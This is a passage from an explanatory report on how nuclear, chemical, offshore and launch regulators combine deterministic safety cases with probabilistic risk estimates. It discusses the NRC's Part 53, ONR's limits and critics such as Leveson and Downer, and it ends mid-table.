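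The licensee must usually assume that something else breaks as well. This is the single-failure criterion, which the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* made part of American law in 1971. A safety system must still do its job if any one component fails, and several components disabled by one event count as a single failure. To check a cooling system with two emergency pumps, the licensee assumes that each pump, valve and power supply fails in turn, then repeats the accident calculation with whichever failure leaves the core hottest. If one pump cannot cool the core alone, the licensee has to change the design.

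The criterion is easy to check and needs no failure rates, but it is crude. Two pumps pass whether each fails 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 1,000. Adding a third pump of a different make earns no credit because two are already enough, even though it made a core melt about a hundred times rarer in the earlier example. The Atomic Energy Commission knew that its criteria were incomplete. It left open how to treat pipes and other parts that do not move, and duplicates that fail together because of a shared weakness, and the version now in the Code of Federal Regulations still leaves both questions open.

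**Conservative margins** protect against errors in the physics. After a large pipe break in an American water-cooled reactor, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), a temperature that damages the tubes but does not make them shatter. In the traditional calculation, the licensee adds 20% to the 1971 standard's figure for the heat that the fuel gives off after shutdown. If the calculated temperature is still below the limit, the core will survive even if the analyst has made a modest mistake, but margins do not protect against accidents that nobody chose to analyse.

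### Defence in depth

As a last resort, this kind of safety case assumes that a defence fails anyway. WASH-740, as quoted by the NRC (2016), already stated that even the destruction of the core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". In a typical power reactor, the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the steel cooling circuit and the containment building each hold in radioactivity. Operators and emergency planners add further layers, from shutting the reactor down early to evacuating people nearby.

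To show defence in depth, the licensee takes each serious fault and identifies what should prevent it, what would control it and what would limit the harm if control failed. Then it looks for anything that could disable two of these layers at once, such as a fire in a room that contains the cables for both. If it finds one, it separates the layers or adds another of a different kind.

Relying on layers of defence is attractive because a layer can work against accidents nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, the containment kept in nearly all the dangerous material. Its designers had sized it for a large pipe break, and nobody had analysed that plant for the sequence of failures that occurred. A probabilistic analysis that omitted this sequence would not have counted the containment's protection against it.

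The layers of defence at Fukushima Daiichi looked separate on paper, but in 2011 one tsunami flooded the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three cores melted. Supporters of stating probabilities conclude that counting layers is not enough, because the benefit of each depends on how often it fails together with the others. It is also hard for a licensee to know when it has enough layers, because people have not always defined defence in depth consistently, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*.

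### When there is no second barrier

For some components, no other system can compensate if they fail. If the steel vessel around a reactor core burst, the emergency pumps could not keep the core covered, and fragments might break the containment. A licensee cannot satisfy the single-failure criterion by fitting a spare vessel. It cannot measure the failure rate either, because no vessel of this kind has burst in service. Records of ordinary boilers are a poor substitute because those boilers use different steel and receive less careful inspection.

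British licensees deal with this by arguing for "incredibility of failure", that is, by making failure so implausible that the plant need not be able to survive it. An advisory group of British structural engineers, TAGSI, organised the argument into four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the licensee shows |
|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | It used well-understood steel, few welds and repeated inspections |
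| Functional testing | The finished vessel withstood more than its working pressure |
| Failure analysis | The largest crack that inspectors could miss would not grow enough to burst it |
| Forewarning | Later inspections, leak detectors and steel samples would reveal deterioration in time |

The failure analysis is numerical. Suppose inspectors reliably find cracks deeper than 15 millimetres, a crack could grow by 5 millimetres over the vessel's life, and the vessel would burst only if a crack reached 60 millimetres. The deepest crack the licensee could have missed would then grow to 20 millimetres, a third of the critical depth. For Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water reactor, a separate centre tested the inspection methods on steel blocks with deliberate flaws, so that the figure for what inspectors could reliably find did not depend on their own judgement.

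Several lines of evidence are more convincing than one because a mistake in the factory need not affect the pressure test or the crack calculation. In 2012, inspectors at two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, found thousands of small flaws in vessels that had been in service for about thirty years. The flaws almost certainly dated from manufacture, so the evidence of sound manufacture had been wrong. The inspections revealed this before either vessel failed, and the regulator eventually accepted an analysis showing that the flaws were harmless.

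But the lines of evidence are not completely independent. If engineers overestimate the steel's toughness, they will misjudge both the critical crack size and how often to inspect for cracks. Supporters of probabilities would add that "incredible" sounds like a very low probability, and that analysts can calculate one from the spread of possible crack sizes and steel strengths. Such a calculation helps to compare inspection schedules, but it can't establish the absolute figure because that depends on the rarest cracks and the weakest steel, where data are scarcest. American regulators do accept a probability in a related decision. The Code of Federal Regulations (*10 CFR 50 App A*) allows a licensee not to design for the whipping and jets from a broken pipe if analyses show that the probability of a rupture is "extremely low".

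### What the numbers omit

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, objects that probabilistic analysis omits many of the causes that matter most. Analysts include valves because they have failure rates for them, but they have none for the weak points that Apostolakis concedes, such as design errors, software and safety culture. Software does not wear out, and it can cause an accident while running exactly as its programmers wrote it.

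One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding had probably produced a false signal of touchdown, causing the software to shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, so an analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the parts would have missed the accident.

A list of design-basis accidents would also have missed the false signal unless somebody had thought of it, and the single-failure criterion covers broken parts, not working parts that interact badly. Leveson's objection therefore counts against most deterministic analysis too. It supports using a physical bound, and it supports looking for dangerous interactions before deciding whether to estimate how likely they are.

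Leveson also objects to safety cases themselves. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Her usual example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that he called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

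Other specialists share part of this worry. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) thinks it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that companies write them only after finishing the design, but find the criticism about confirmation bias credible. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, reports no systematic difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those who don't, though this is one practitioner's impression.

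The Nimrod case suggests that requiring probabilities might help. The safety case rated fuel leaks as "improbable", although the fleet's maintenance records listed many of them. If the writers had been required to give a yearly frequency, someone could have quickly checked it against those records. But a biased analyst can choose convenient inputs, and adding a number for confidence in the whole argument does not solve this problem. NASA (2016) reviewed proposals for calculating such confidence, reported little evidence that they were trustworthy, and showed that they could give implausible results.

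### What tests cannot verify

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, doubts that anyone can know that a new machine is extremely reliable. In outline, his argument is:

1. Nobody can test a complex machine for long enough to observe a failure rate as low as regulators want.
2. Engineers must therefore infer the rate from shorter tests, models and assumptions about which failures are independent.
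3. Some of these assumptions may be wrong in ways that no available test would reveal.
4. The calculated rate may therefore be badly wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand.

The 1988 Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 accident illustrates the third step. Part of the cabin roof tore off in flight, and a flight attendant died. The designers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap and let the air out gently. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up.

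Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as their makers say. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2016) attributes this to experience rather than calculation. Thousands of similar aircraft fly millions of hours, investigators learn from the crashes, and manufacturers change their designs slowly. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and society cannot tolerate many meltdowns to learn from. In his view, a reactor's calculated reliability therefore lacks the support that makes an airliner's believable.

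This is a strong objection to a regulator relying on a figure such as one failure in 10 million years. It is weaker against using probabilities to choose between two designs, since an error that affects both may leave their ranking unchanged. The objection also applies to claims about defences. The flap in the 737's skin was a defence that engineers had tested and wrongly trusted. A licensee who says that a containment will hold, without saying how often it might not, relies on the same kind of inference. Downer's argument leaves the safety case more or less intact only where the amount of material limits the harm.

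### Harms to exclude at any odds

Some people object to event probabilities on moral grounds. A company that multiplies the harm from a catastrophe by a small enough probability can make it look like a minor harm to be weighed against cheaper electricity. But the people who would die may not have agreed to the risk or share in the benefit, and if a region becomes uninhabitable, no later profit makes up for it. On this view, a regulator should refuse to accept some possible harms, without asking how likely they are.

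The sociologist Charles Perrow came close to this position in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complex ways and leave operators little time to intervene. He was most concerned about systems that could, as Ohio University's *Book Review* puts it, kill hundreds of people at one blow, and he thought that society should abandon nuclear power. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record could disprove his prediction. But the moral argument does not depend on the prediction, because someone can think a catastrophe unlikely and still deny that a company has the right to impose that risk on others.

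Taken literally, a rule against possible catastrophes "whatever the odds" would forbid almost everything. An aircraft could crash into a full stadium, and a meteorite could hit a chlorine tank. Refusing one technology may also mean relying on another that could cause catastrophes, and Perrow himself considered what the alternatives would cost. Anyone who applies the rule has to disregard some possibilities as too remote, and supporters of probabilities will ask how remote a possibility must be before it can be disregarded.

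The rule is easier to defend as a guide to design. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed it up in the title of a 1978 paper, "What you don't have, can't leak". If the factory could work with 1 tonne of chlorine instead of 20, the licensee should not be allowed to keep the larger tank merely because it has calculated that a rupture is rare. If the process needs 20 tonnes, the regulator must still either forbid the factory or accept some chance of a lethal cloud.

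## The case for using probabilities as one input among several

Most nuclear regulators now expect the licensee of a power reactor to estimate how often serious accidents would happen, but they do not rely on the estimate alone to decide whether the plant may run. American regulators call this approach risk-informed regulation, and some researchers have proposed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI in the same way. The reasoning is that calculations and engineering rules miss different things. Rasmussen's team found the two valves at Surry that traditional methods had missed, while the containment at Three Mile Island held during an accident that nobody had calculated for that plant. A regulator who insists on both kinds of analysis has some protection when either is wrong, but will also turn down some safe proposals because each has more tests to pass.

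### The American safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted two qualitative safety goals. As the NRC later summarised them, people living near a nuclear plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no greater than that from other viable ways to generate electricity. The commission then defined "significant" numerically. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), the risk of fatal cancer from reactors should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should likewise not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other kinds of accidents. Americans' yearly risk was about 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer and 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents, so the yearly limits were about 2 in a million and 5 in 10 million.

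To check a plant directly against these limits, an analyst has to calculate where the radioactivity would go and whom it would reach. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures. One is the frequency of core damage, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The other is the frequency of large early releases, with a benchmark of 1 in 100,000. In these releases, radioactivity escapes before people nearby can take shelter or leave. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, the plant meets the cancer limit if each accident gives a typical neighbour less than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer (0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02).

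The NRC's commissioners have been wary of adding quantitative guidelines. In 1998 they warned their staff that too many would make the policy "overly prescriptive", according to a staff paper (NRC, 1999). The staff then proposed changing the prevention of core damage from an "objective" to a "goal", a word that would imply a higher status, according to a voting record (NRC, 2000).

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

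In 1995 the commission decided to use PRA more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its deterministic rules. Its staff could use PRA to relax a needlessly cautious rule or to support a new one, but licensees had to obey the existing rules until the commission changed them.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies this policy to licensees who want to change a plant that the NRC has already licensed, for example by testing a valve less often. Under the current version, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a change should meet five principles:

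1. It complies with the regulations, unless the licensee is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It leaves sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The licensee will monitor the effects.

Only the fourth principle comes with numerical limits on risk:

| Increase in core damage, per reactor-year | Increase in large early releases, per reactor-year | How the NRC responds |
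|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below the benchmark |
| Higher | Higher | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a licensee wants to keep a pump out of service for longer during repairs, which would add 3 in a million to the yearly chance of a core melt. The NRC will consider the request if the plant's total chance of a core melt is 1 in 20,000 a year, but not if it is already 1 in 8,000.

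The licensee has to compare these limits with the mean of its uncertainty range, which can be well above its central estimate. The central estimate for the chlorine tank was once in 100,000 years, but the mean is about once in 19,000 years if the engineers' uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The limits are therefore harder to meet for a licensee that knows less, even if its central estimate stays the same.

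The NRC also expects the licensee to try reasonable alternative assumptions and to consider what the model leaves out, such as the effect of a badly run organisation. Partly because of these gaps, it permits only small increases in risk, although in theory it could have let risk rise until only the minimum protection required by law remained.

### A change that passes the calculation but weakens the defences

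The NRC's second and fourth principles can conflict. Suppose a licensee wants to run its reactor at higher power. After a large pipe break, the spilled water collects at the bottom of the containment building, and emergency pumps send it back through the core. At the higher power this water would be hotter, and it might boil as it entered the pumps, which would stop them working. The licensee points out that steam from the break would raise the pressure inside the sealed building, and so raise the water's boiling point. The pumps would therefore work, provided the building did not leak.

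The licensee estimates that a large break happens once in 10,000 years, and that the building is unsealed 1 time in 2,000, for instance because someone has left a valve open. The change would then add core melts at a yearly frequency of

1/10,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/20,000,000

Each of these would also be a large early release, because the building would already be open. The increase is still small enough for the top row of the table in both columns.

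Before the change, an open valve would have left the pumps running and the core intact, while a pump failure would have melted the core inside a sealed building. After the change, one open valve could both melt the core and let the radioactivity out. One of the NRC's seven considerations for judging defence in depth is whether a change makes barriers more likely to fail together, so its staff could refuse this change without disputing the licensee's arithmetic. The licensee would then have to fit larger coolers, buy pumps that tolerate hotter water, or give up the extra power.

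Whether a refusal is sensible depends on the evidence for the licensee's figure of 1 in 2,000. If the building is really unsealed 1 time in 50, the extra releases would come once in 500,000 years, which is so often that the NRC would not normally consider the change. If thousands of leak tests support the licensee's figure, a refusal would make the licensee spend a great deal to prevent an accident expected once in 20 million years.

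The NRC has faced this choice with real plants. It recognises that some licences rely on containment pressure in this way, and that it may not be possible to keep barriers completely independent in every accident. When the commissioners considered the practice in 2011, they told the staff to word the guidance on defence in depth more precisely.

### British limits and objectives

In Britain, ONR gives its inspectors numerical targets, each with two levels. The basic safety level is a limit that any new plant should meet. The basic safety objective is stricter, often by a factor of 100. Once a plant has reached the objective, inspectors need not press for improvements, but the licensee's ALARP duty still applies. In its 2026 draft, ONR renames the objective the "regulatory focus level" because it is not meant as a target for licensees. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

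For accidents at one facility that would expose somebody off the site, ONR proposes these levels:

| Dose (millisieverts) | Basic safety level | Regulatory focus level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 | Once a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| 1–10 | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 10–100 | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 100–1,000 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

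A dose ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, as in the later versions of Farmer's line with a slope of −1. Unlike Farmer's line, each level limits the total frequency of all accidents in its band. A separate indicator covers accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more, with a basic safety level of 1 in 100,000 a year and a focus level of 1 in 10 million a year.

A licensee cannot make its case with these figures alone. ONR starts from good engineering practice and does not let licensees use cost-benefit analysis to undermine it. For a power reactor, the licensee must also analyse faults both deterministically and with a PRA. The deterministic analysis covers each fault expected more often than about once in 100,000 years, together with the worst single failure in the safety systems. The PRA also covers rarer faults and those in which several safety systems fail. If one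 class of accident contributes a tenth or more of the total risk, ONR expects the licensee to understand and justify this even if the total is low, because otherwise the plant's safety might depend on a single estimate being right.

### Matching the analysis to the hazard

Under the principle of proportionality, regulators expect a licensee to analyse its plant more deeply as the hazard rises. In its draft, ONR usually expects at least some basic deterministic analysis. It also expects a PRA for power reactors, complex designs and plants whose risk might approach its limits, and further analysis of severe accidents where the hazard is high. The university's small reactor might need no PRA. For plant changes, the NRC similarly expects a more thorough PRA from a licensee that relies on it more heavily.

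Some people in industry think regulators still ask for too much. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* notes that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and argues that one line of justification should be enough for a sufficiently low risk. This is reasonable if someone has already shown that the risk is low. When the size of a radiological hazard is uncertain, ONR expects the licensee to err on the side of safety.

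Proportionality also means that a licensee does the most calculation where the hazard is greatest, but accidents at such plants are often too rare for anyone to check the results against experience. ONR tells inspectors they may concentrate on the hazard itself when it is particularly high or when knowledge of the risk is very uncertain. An inspector may therefore give little weight to the final figure from the licensee with the most elaborate PRA.

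### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call an argument two-legged if it supports one claim with two separate bodies of evidence. British regulators have relied on such arguments when neither leg would be convincing enough alone, including for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%.

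The legs are rarely independent. Suppose that both rely on the same estimate of the highest possible tsunami, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the rest of each leg's 10% chance of being unsound comes from unrelated mistakes. The chance that both legs are unsound is then just over 5%. Adding the second leg cuts the doubt by about half, whereas assuming independence would put it at 1%, a tenth of the doubt in a single leg.

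In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) modelled a safety system supported by two lines of argument, or legs, one based on testing and the other on verifying the software against its specification. In a plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt to a third. But they also showed that a second leg can leave people less confident than before, even when all its evidence is favourable.

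This can happen when a result is suspiciously good. Imagine 1,000 systems that have passed their tests (the figures are invented):

- 900 are safe, and the engineers tested them against a sound specification.
- 20 are unsafe but passed by luck.
- 80 had a specification too vague to show up faults, and 40 of these are unsafe.

So far 60 of the 1,000 systems are unsafe, or 6%. Reviewers now compare each system's code with its specification. They find trivial discrepancies in half of the 900, problems in all of the 20, and nothing in any of the 80, because code cannot contradict a vague specification. That leaves 530 systems with a perfect review, of which 40 are unsafe, or 7.5%. The perfect review rules out the 20 lucky systems but nearly doubles the chance that the specification was vague. Littlewood and Wright took no position on how often real experts face such cases.

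A licensee's deterministic analysis and its PRA are also less independent than they look. Both start from much the same list of faults and often use the same drawings and computer models, so a mistake in any of these can cause errors in both. The regulator should check what the two analyses share before relying much on their agreement. Doing both is still worthwhile because they also address different questions. In the containment pressure example, applying the second principle revealed a weakness that the frequency calculation had treated as negligible.

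### Criticisms from both sides

Supporters of probabilities complain that a number has no practical use if it never decides anything. Lawrence (2026), in *Risk at the Center*, calls risk an "afterthought" in the older American licensing rules, under which a plant that complied with everything counted as safe whatever the results of its probabilistic risk assessment. She welcomes the new Part 53 rules, which give risk assessment a larger role. Regulators that use numbers still keep a lot of discretion. The NRC describes the boundaries in its guide as deliberately blurry, and lets a licensee argue that a change belongs in a more lenient row of the table. ONR's risk framework has no legal force of its own.

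The reply to Lawrence's criticism is that the estimated risk changes what the licensee has to prove. The American regulator will not normally consider a change that would add more than 1 core melt in 100,000 years. A British plant that exceeds a basic safety level should keep running only if the licensee can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and ONR will consider shutting it down. A high estimate can therefore stop a project, even though a low one is not enough to get it approved. Lawrence's criticism is stronger against the original licensing of older plants, where a high estimate might have had no effect.

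Sceptics of probabilities worry, conversely, that the number dominates in practice. An inspector can defend a decision more easily by pointing to a figure below a limit than by explaining why two barriers seem too closely connected. Licensees also have a reason to keep adjusting a calculation until it passes. ONR warns inspectors against being drawn into arguments about such adjustments, since a small revision "does not make an unsafe situation safe". It tells them to take a pessimistic view of any estimate that only just meets a target. The warning suggests that ONR thinks the temptation is real, but it does not show how often inspectors give in.

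Regulators can try to protect engineering judgement by listing what it should cover, as the NRC did with its seven considerations. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American nuclear industry, objected to the NRC that such a list might be overly prescriptive. A licensee can work through such a list as mechanically as it can compare a frequency with a limit.

Both criticisms could be right about different decisions if officials cite the number when it supports their view and call it uncertain when it does not. The most informative cases are those where the calculation and the engineering judgement conflicted. If a regulator published these cases with its reasons, outsiders could see how often the number had changed the decision.

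## What regulators of hazardous industries can and do require

A regulator can require probabilities only if the law allows it to, and the law may give it any of three powers. The first is to demand an estimate, so that a safety case without one is incomplete. The second is to prescribe the method, for instance by insisting on a PRA or fixing the assumptions in the calculation. The third is to refuse permission because the estimated risk is too high. A regulator can have one of these powers without the others. For example, it might make the owner of the chlorine tank estimate how often the tank will rupture, but have no limit to compare the estimate with. Supporters of requiring probabilities usually want the first power, while many of the objections are to the second or third.

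### Chemical plants

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, requires companies that store the largest quantities of dangerous substances to write a safety report, which is a kind of safety case. For a site that stores only chlorine, the threshold is 25 tonnes. The invented tank holds 20 tonnes, so the factory would not have to write one.

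The report must describe the possible major accidents and "their probability or the conditions under which they occur", so the company can choose which of the two to give. It could write that the tank will rupture once in 100,000 years. It could instead write that gas will escape if a lorry knocks off a valve while the shut-off system is out of service, without saying how likely that is. Either way, the company must assess how far the harm from each accident would extend and how severe it would be, and show the affected area on a map or in some equivalent way.

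Britain copied this wording almost exactly into *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH), but British companies have less freedom in practice than the "or" suggests, because COMAH also requires them to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. HSE interprets this as the ALARP duty, and a company can hardly argue that a safeguard costs too much for the risk it removes without some idea of how likely the accident is. HSE therefore usually expects the report to address likelihood, though for smaller hazards it accepts likelihoods expressed in words or bands.

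Neither Seveso III nor COMAH sets a limit on yearly risk, although some European countries apply one when deciding where houses may be built. The authorities must stop a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. An inspector would therefore have to identify what is wrong with the measures, and a high risk figure alone would not be enough.

American law goes further in separating consequences from likelihood. Under the Risk Management Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1996, a company with more than a threshold quantity of a dangerous chemical must calculate its worst-case release but need not say how likely it is. The EPA fixes most of the assumptions. For a gas such as chlorine, the company assumes that its largest vessel empties in ten minutes, on a calm night when the air hardly mixes. It may count on passive defences, such as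 a building around the tank, but not on anything that has to switch on. The company then calculates how far the gas would travel before it was thin enough for nearly everyone to breathe for an hour without serious lasting harm, and estimates how many people live within that distance.

The company must also describe an accident that is "more likely" than the worst case and would still reach people outside the fence, if such an accident is possible. In this scenario it may assume that automatic valves work. "More likely" is a comparison, so the company can comply without estimating how often either accident would happen.

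The EPA's rule thus prescribes a method in detail without demanding a probability. This suits the purpose of telling fire brigades and neighbours what they might face. The rule also rewards companies for reducing the possible harm. A company has much lighter duties if its worst case would not reach the public and no accident has caused serious harm off the site for five years. But the EPA does not approve a company's plan before the plant runs, and it sets no limit on how many people may live within the worst-case distance, so a company could report that 200,000 people live there and still operate. Publishing worst cases also has drawbacks. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the results because it feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets.

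### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

In July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died, many of them in an accommodation block that filled with smoke while they waited for instructions. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every platform have a safety case. He also wanted companies to use quantitative risk assessment (QRA), the offshore industry's name for PRA, to show, among other things, that the crew's refuge would last long enough for them to escape.

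The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made both recommendations law. They defined QRA as including calculations of the frequency and size of hazardous events, and required companies to use the results to show that they had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. A platform could not operate unless HSE had accepted its safety case. HSE's guidance also set a limit of once in 1,000 years on how often accidents should destroy the refuge before people could leave. HSE therefore had the first two powers and something close to the third, although the limit covered only one part of the platform and was not in the regulations.

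New regulations in 2005 dropped the explicit requirement for QRA. Companies still had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and evaluate the risks, but the regulations no longer specified how. HSE advised that a qualitative assessment might be enough for a small platform with no permanent crew, while a large one with complicated processes would normally need QRA. The current regulations, from 2015, implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The directive requires companies to assess both the likelihood and the consequences of major hazards, but does not require them to express the likelihood as a number.

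Britain gave up only the rule that every platform needed the same kind of analysis. By 2005 the companies that ran large platforms had been using QRA for more than a decade, and HSE still expected it from them. The change may have made little difference to the platforms where most people worked. This history is therefore limited support for opponents of compulsory probabilities, who could cite it as a case of a regulator trying them and giving them up.

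### Rocket launches

American regulators use the third power openly for rocket launches. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, allows a company to begin a flight only if the risks to the public satisfy numerical criteria. One limits expected casualties to 1 per 10,000 launches. Another limits any individual's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million per launch. A company that estimates 2 casualties per 10,000 launches must move the flight path, clear more people from the area or obtain a waiver, even if its engineering is good.

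The first limit is an average, so it has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by consequence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, deals with this separately. The company can fit a system that ends the flight safely if the rocket goes off course, show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would, if it happened, cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average, or persuade the FAA that the rocket has a good enough record. The second option is a consequence argument, which the FAA accepts here even though it also makes permission depend on a probability.

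### Part 53

The NRC now has three sets of rules for licensing power reactors. Under Part 50, the oldest, licensees have relied mainly on deterministic analysis, and the NRC has not generally required new applicants to submit a PRA. Under Part 52, which lets a company get a single licence to build and operate a plant, the application must describe the plant's PRA and its results, according to NRC guidance. Both parts still rely mainly on deterministic rules. Part 53, which is voluntary, makes risk evaluation central. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

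The NRC's staff planned to offer two routes within Part 53. In the draft described on the NRC's *Part 53* page, Framework A was led by PRA. Framework B was more deterministic, and a licensee using it could have done without a PRA if its reactor met entry conditions meant for designs whose accidents would do little harm. In March 2024 the commissioners rejected Framework B and told the staff to write a paper on other ways of using it, such as giving it a separate part of the regulations (Safford, 2024, *Staff Requirements*). The version published for comment that October therefore required a PRA from every applicant.

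Many of those who responded wanted the PRA to be optional. They included the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US Nuclear Industry Council and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors. The NRC (2026) summarised their reasons in its responses to 915 comments:

- A full PRA is unnecessary for a reactor with a simple safety case, and not every applicant needs one that covers every kind of hazard.
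- It would add to the information that the licensee has to maintain as part of its licence, without making the plant safer.
- Congress had told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to accommodate other ways of evaluating risk.
- The NRC had already approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor, without insisting on a strict PRA.

Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, also argued that the likelihoods in a PRA are too imprecise to be a key part of regulation. The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority worried instead that the public could not judge whether a licensee had done its PRA properly, because applicants would submit only a summary. The NRC answered that it would review more detail than it usually had under Part 52. But it said it did not want to require licensees to submit the whole analysis again, because the volume had proved impractical in the early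 years of Part 52.

The NRC conceded the main point. Under *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* in the eCFR, a licensee must perform a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination, and use them together with other accepted engineering methods. It must update the analysis at least every five years. It must also analyse design-basis accidents deterministically, whichever kind of risk evaluation it chooses.

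The NRC refused to let a licensee base its whole case on one bounding accident. A licensee may use cautious assumptions to calculate a particular quantity, such as the dose at the fence. But it must also decide which equipment needs special testing, what the staff must be able to do and which programmes the plant needs, and the NRC did not think anyone could settle all this by analysing a single event. This reasoning supports studying many accidents more than it supports estimating their probabilities. A licensee cannot tell from a bound on the dose which valve most needs inspection, but it might be able to tell from a careful deterministic study of many accidents. It needs frequencies when it wants to inspect some valves less often than others because their failure matters less.

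It is not yet clear whether a licensee could satisfy Part 53 without any event probabilities. The section on analysis does not explicitly require another systematic evaluation to include them, and the NRC acknowledges that methods of this kind are still being developed. But the eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires the licensee to propose "comprehensive risk metrics" and show that the plant meets associated objectives acceptable to the NRC. The commissioners wanted such a metric to approximate the plant's total risk as far as practicable, but they allowed licensees to use bounding methods for particular hazards if the licensees could justify doing so. A licensee might therefore bound the harm from floods and calculate frequencies for equipment failures. It could leave out frequencies altogether only if the NRC accepted another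 measure of total risk.

The rule itself contains no numerical limit on risk. The NRC's staff wanted to include the limits from the agency's safety goals, but the commissioners refused. In edits published with the decision, the NRC explained that it had always intended the goals for nuclear power in general, not as a test for a particular plant. The commissioners also insisted that meeting a risk metric would not by itself show that a plant was safe enough. During the consultation, Tom Gurdziel, a member of the public, asked the NRC to set a specific value for acceptable risk so that everyone would save money. The NRC replied that it would give examples in guidance.

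The NRC can therefore still refuse a licence because the estimated risk is too high, but the rule does not specify what level is too high. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for never defining "safe enough" and predicts that most applicants will adopt the established benchmarks to avoid an argument. If so, the safety goals will work as limits even though they are not legally binding.

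In exchange for evaluating risk more fully, licensees are exempt from some older rules. The NRC's *Part 53* summary of the final version lists the single-failure criterion as one of these rules. Another is the requirement to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant, which the NRC dropped partly because it expects the broader evaluation to cover similar damage. The freedom to avoid a PRA therefore matters more under Part 53, because a licensee that uses a less thorough method has fewer fixed rules to cover what that method misses, although it must still provide defence in depth.

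Reactors whose accidents would have small consequences may get their own licensing route. The NRC rejected the single-accident approach for Part 53 but proposed it two months later in Part 57, a rule for very small reactors that would limit the dose outside the site and the mass of fuel. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC had considered adapting its existing rules but decided that they suited larger or more complex plants. Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026), in *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, explain that if a reactor meets the dose limit without human action, its operators would not need individual licences from the NRC.

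The NRC is also revising Parts 50 and 52. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a July 2026 proposal would let a licensee choose to use PRA results to show that a change to its plant is too minor to need prior approval. The deterministic basis of the licence would remain. Neither this proposal nor Part 57 was final by October, when the NRC completed a rule about demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes that rule as the first major reactor rule finished under the presidential order that led to the revisions.

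| Rules | Must the company estimate likelihood? | Who chooses the method? | Can a high estimate stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III and COMAH | Not in the text, though HSE usually expects it | The company | Not by itself |
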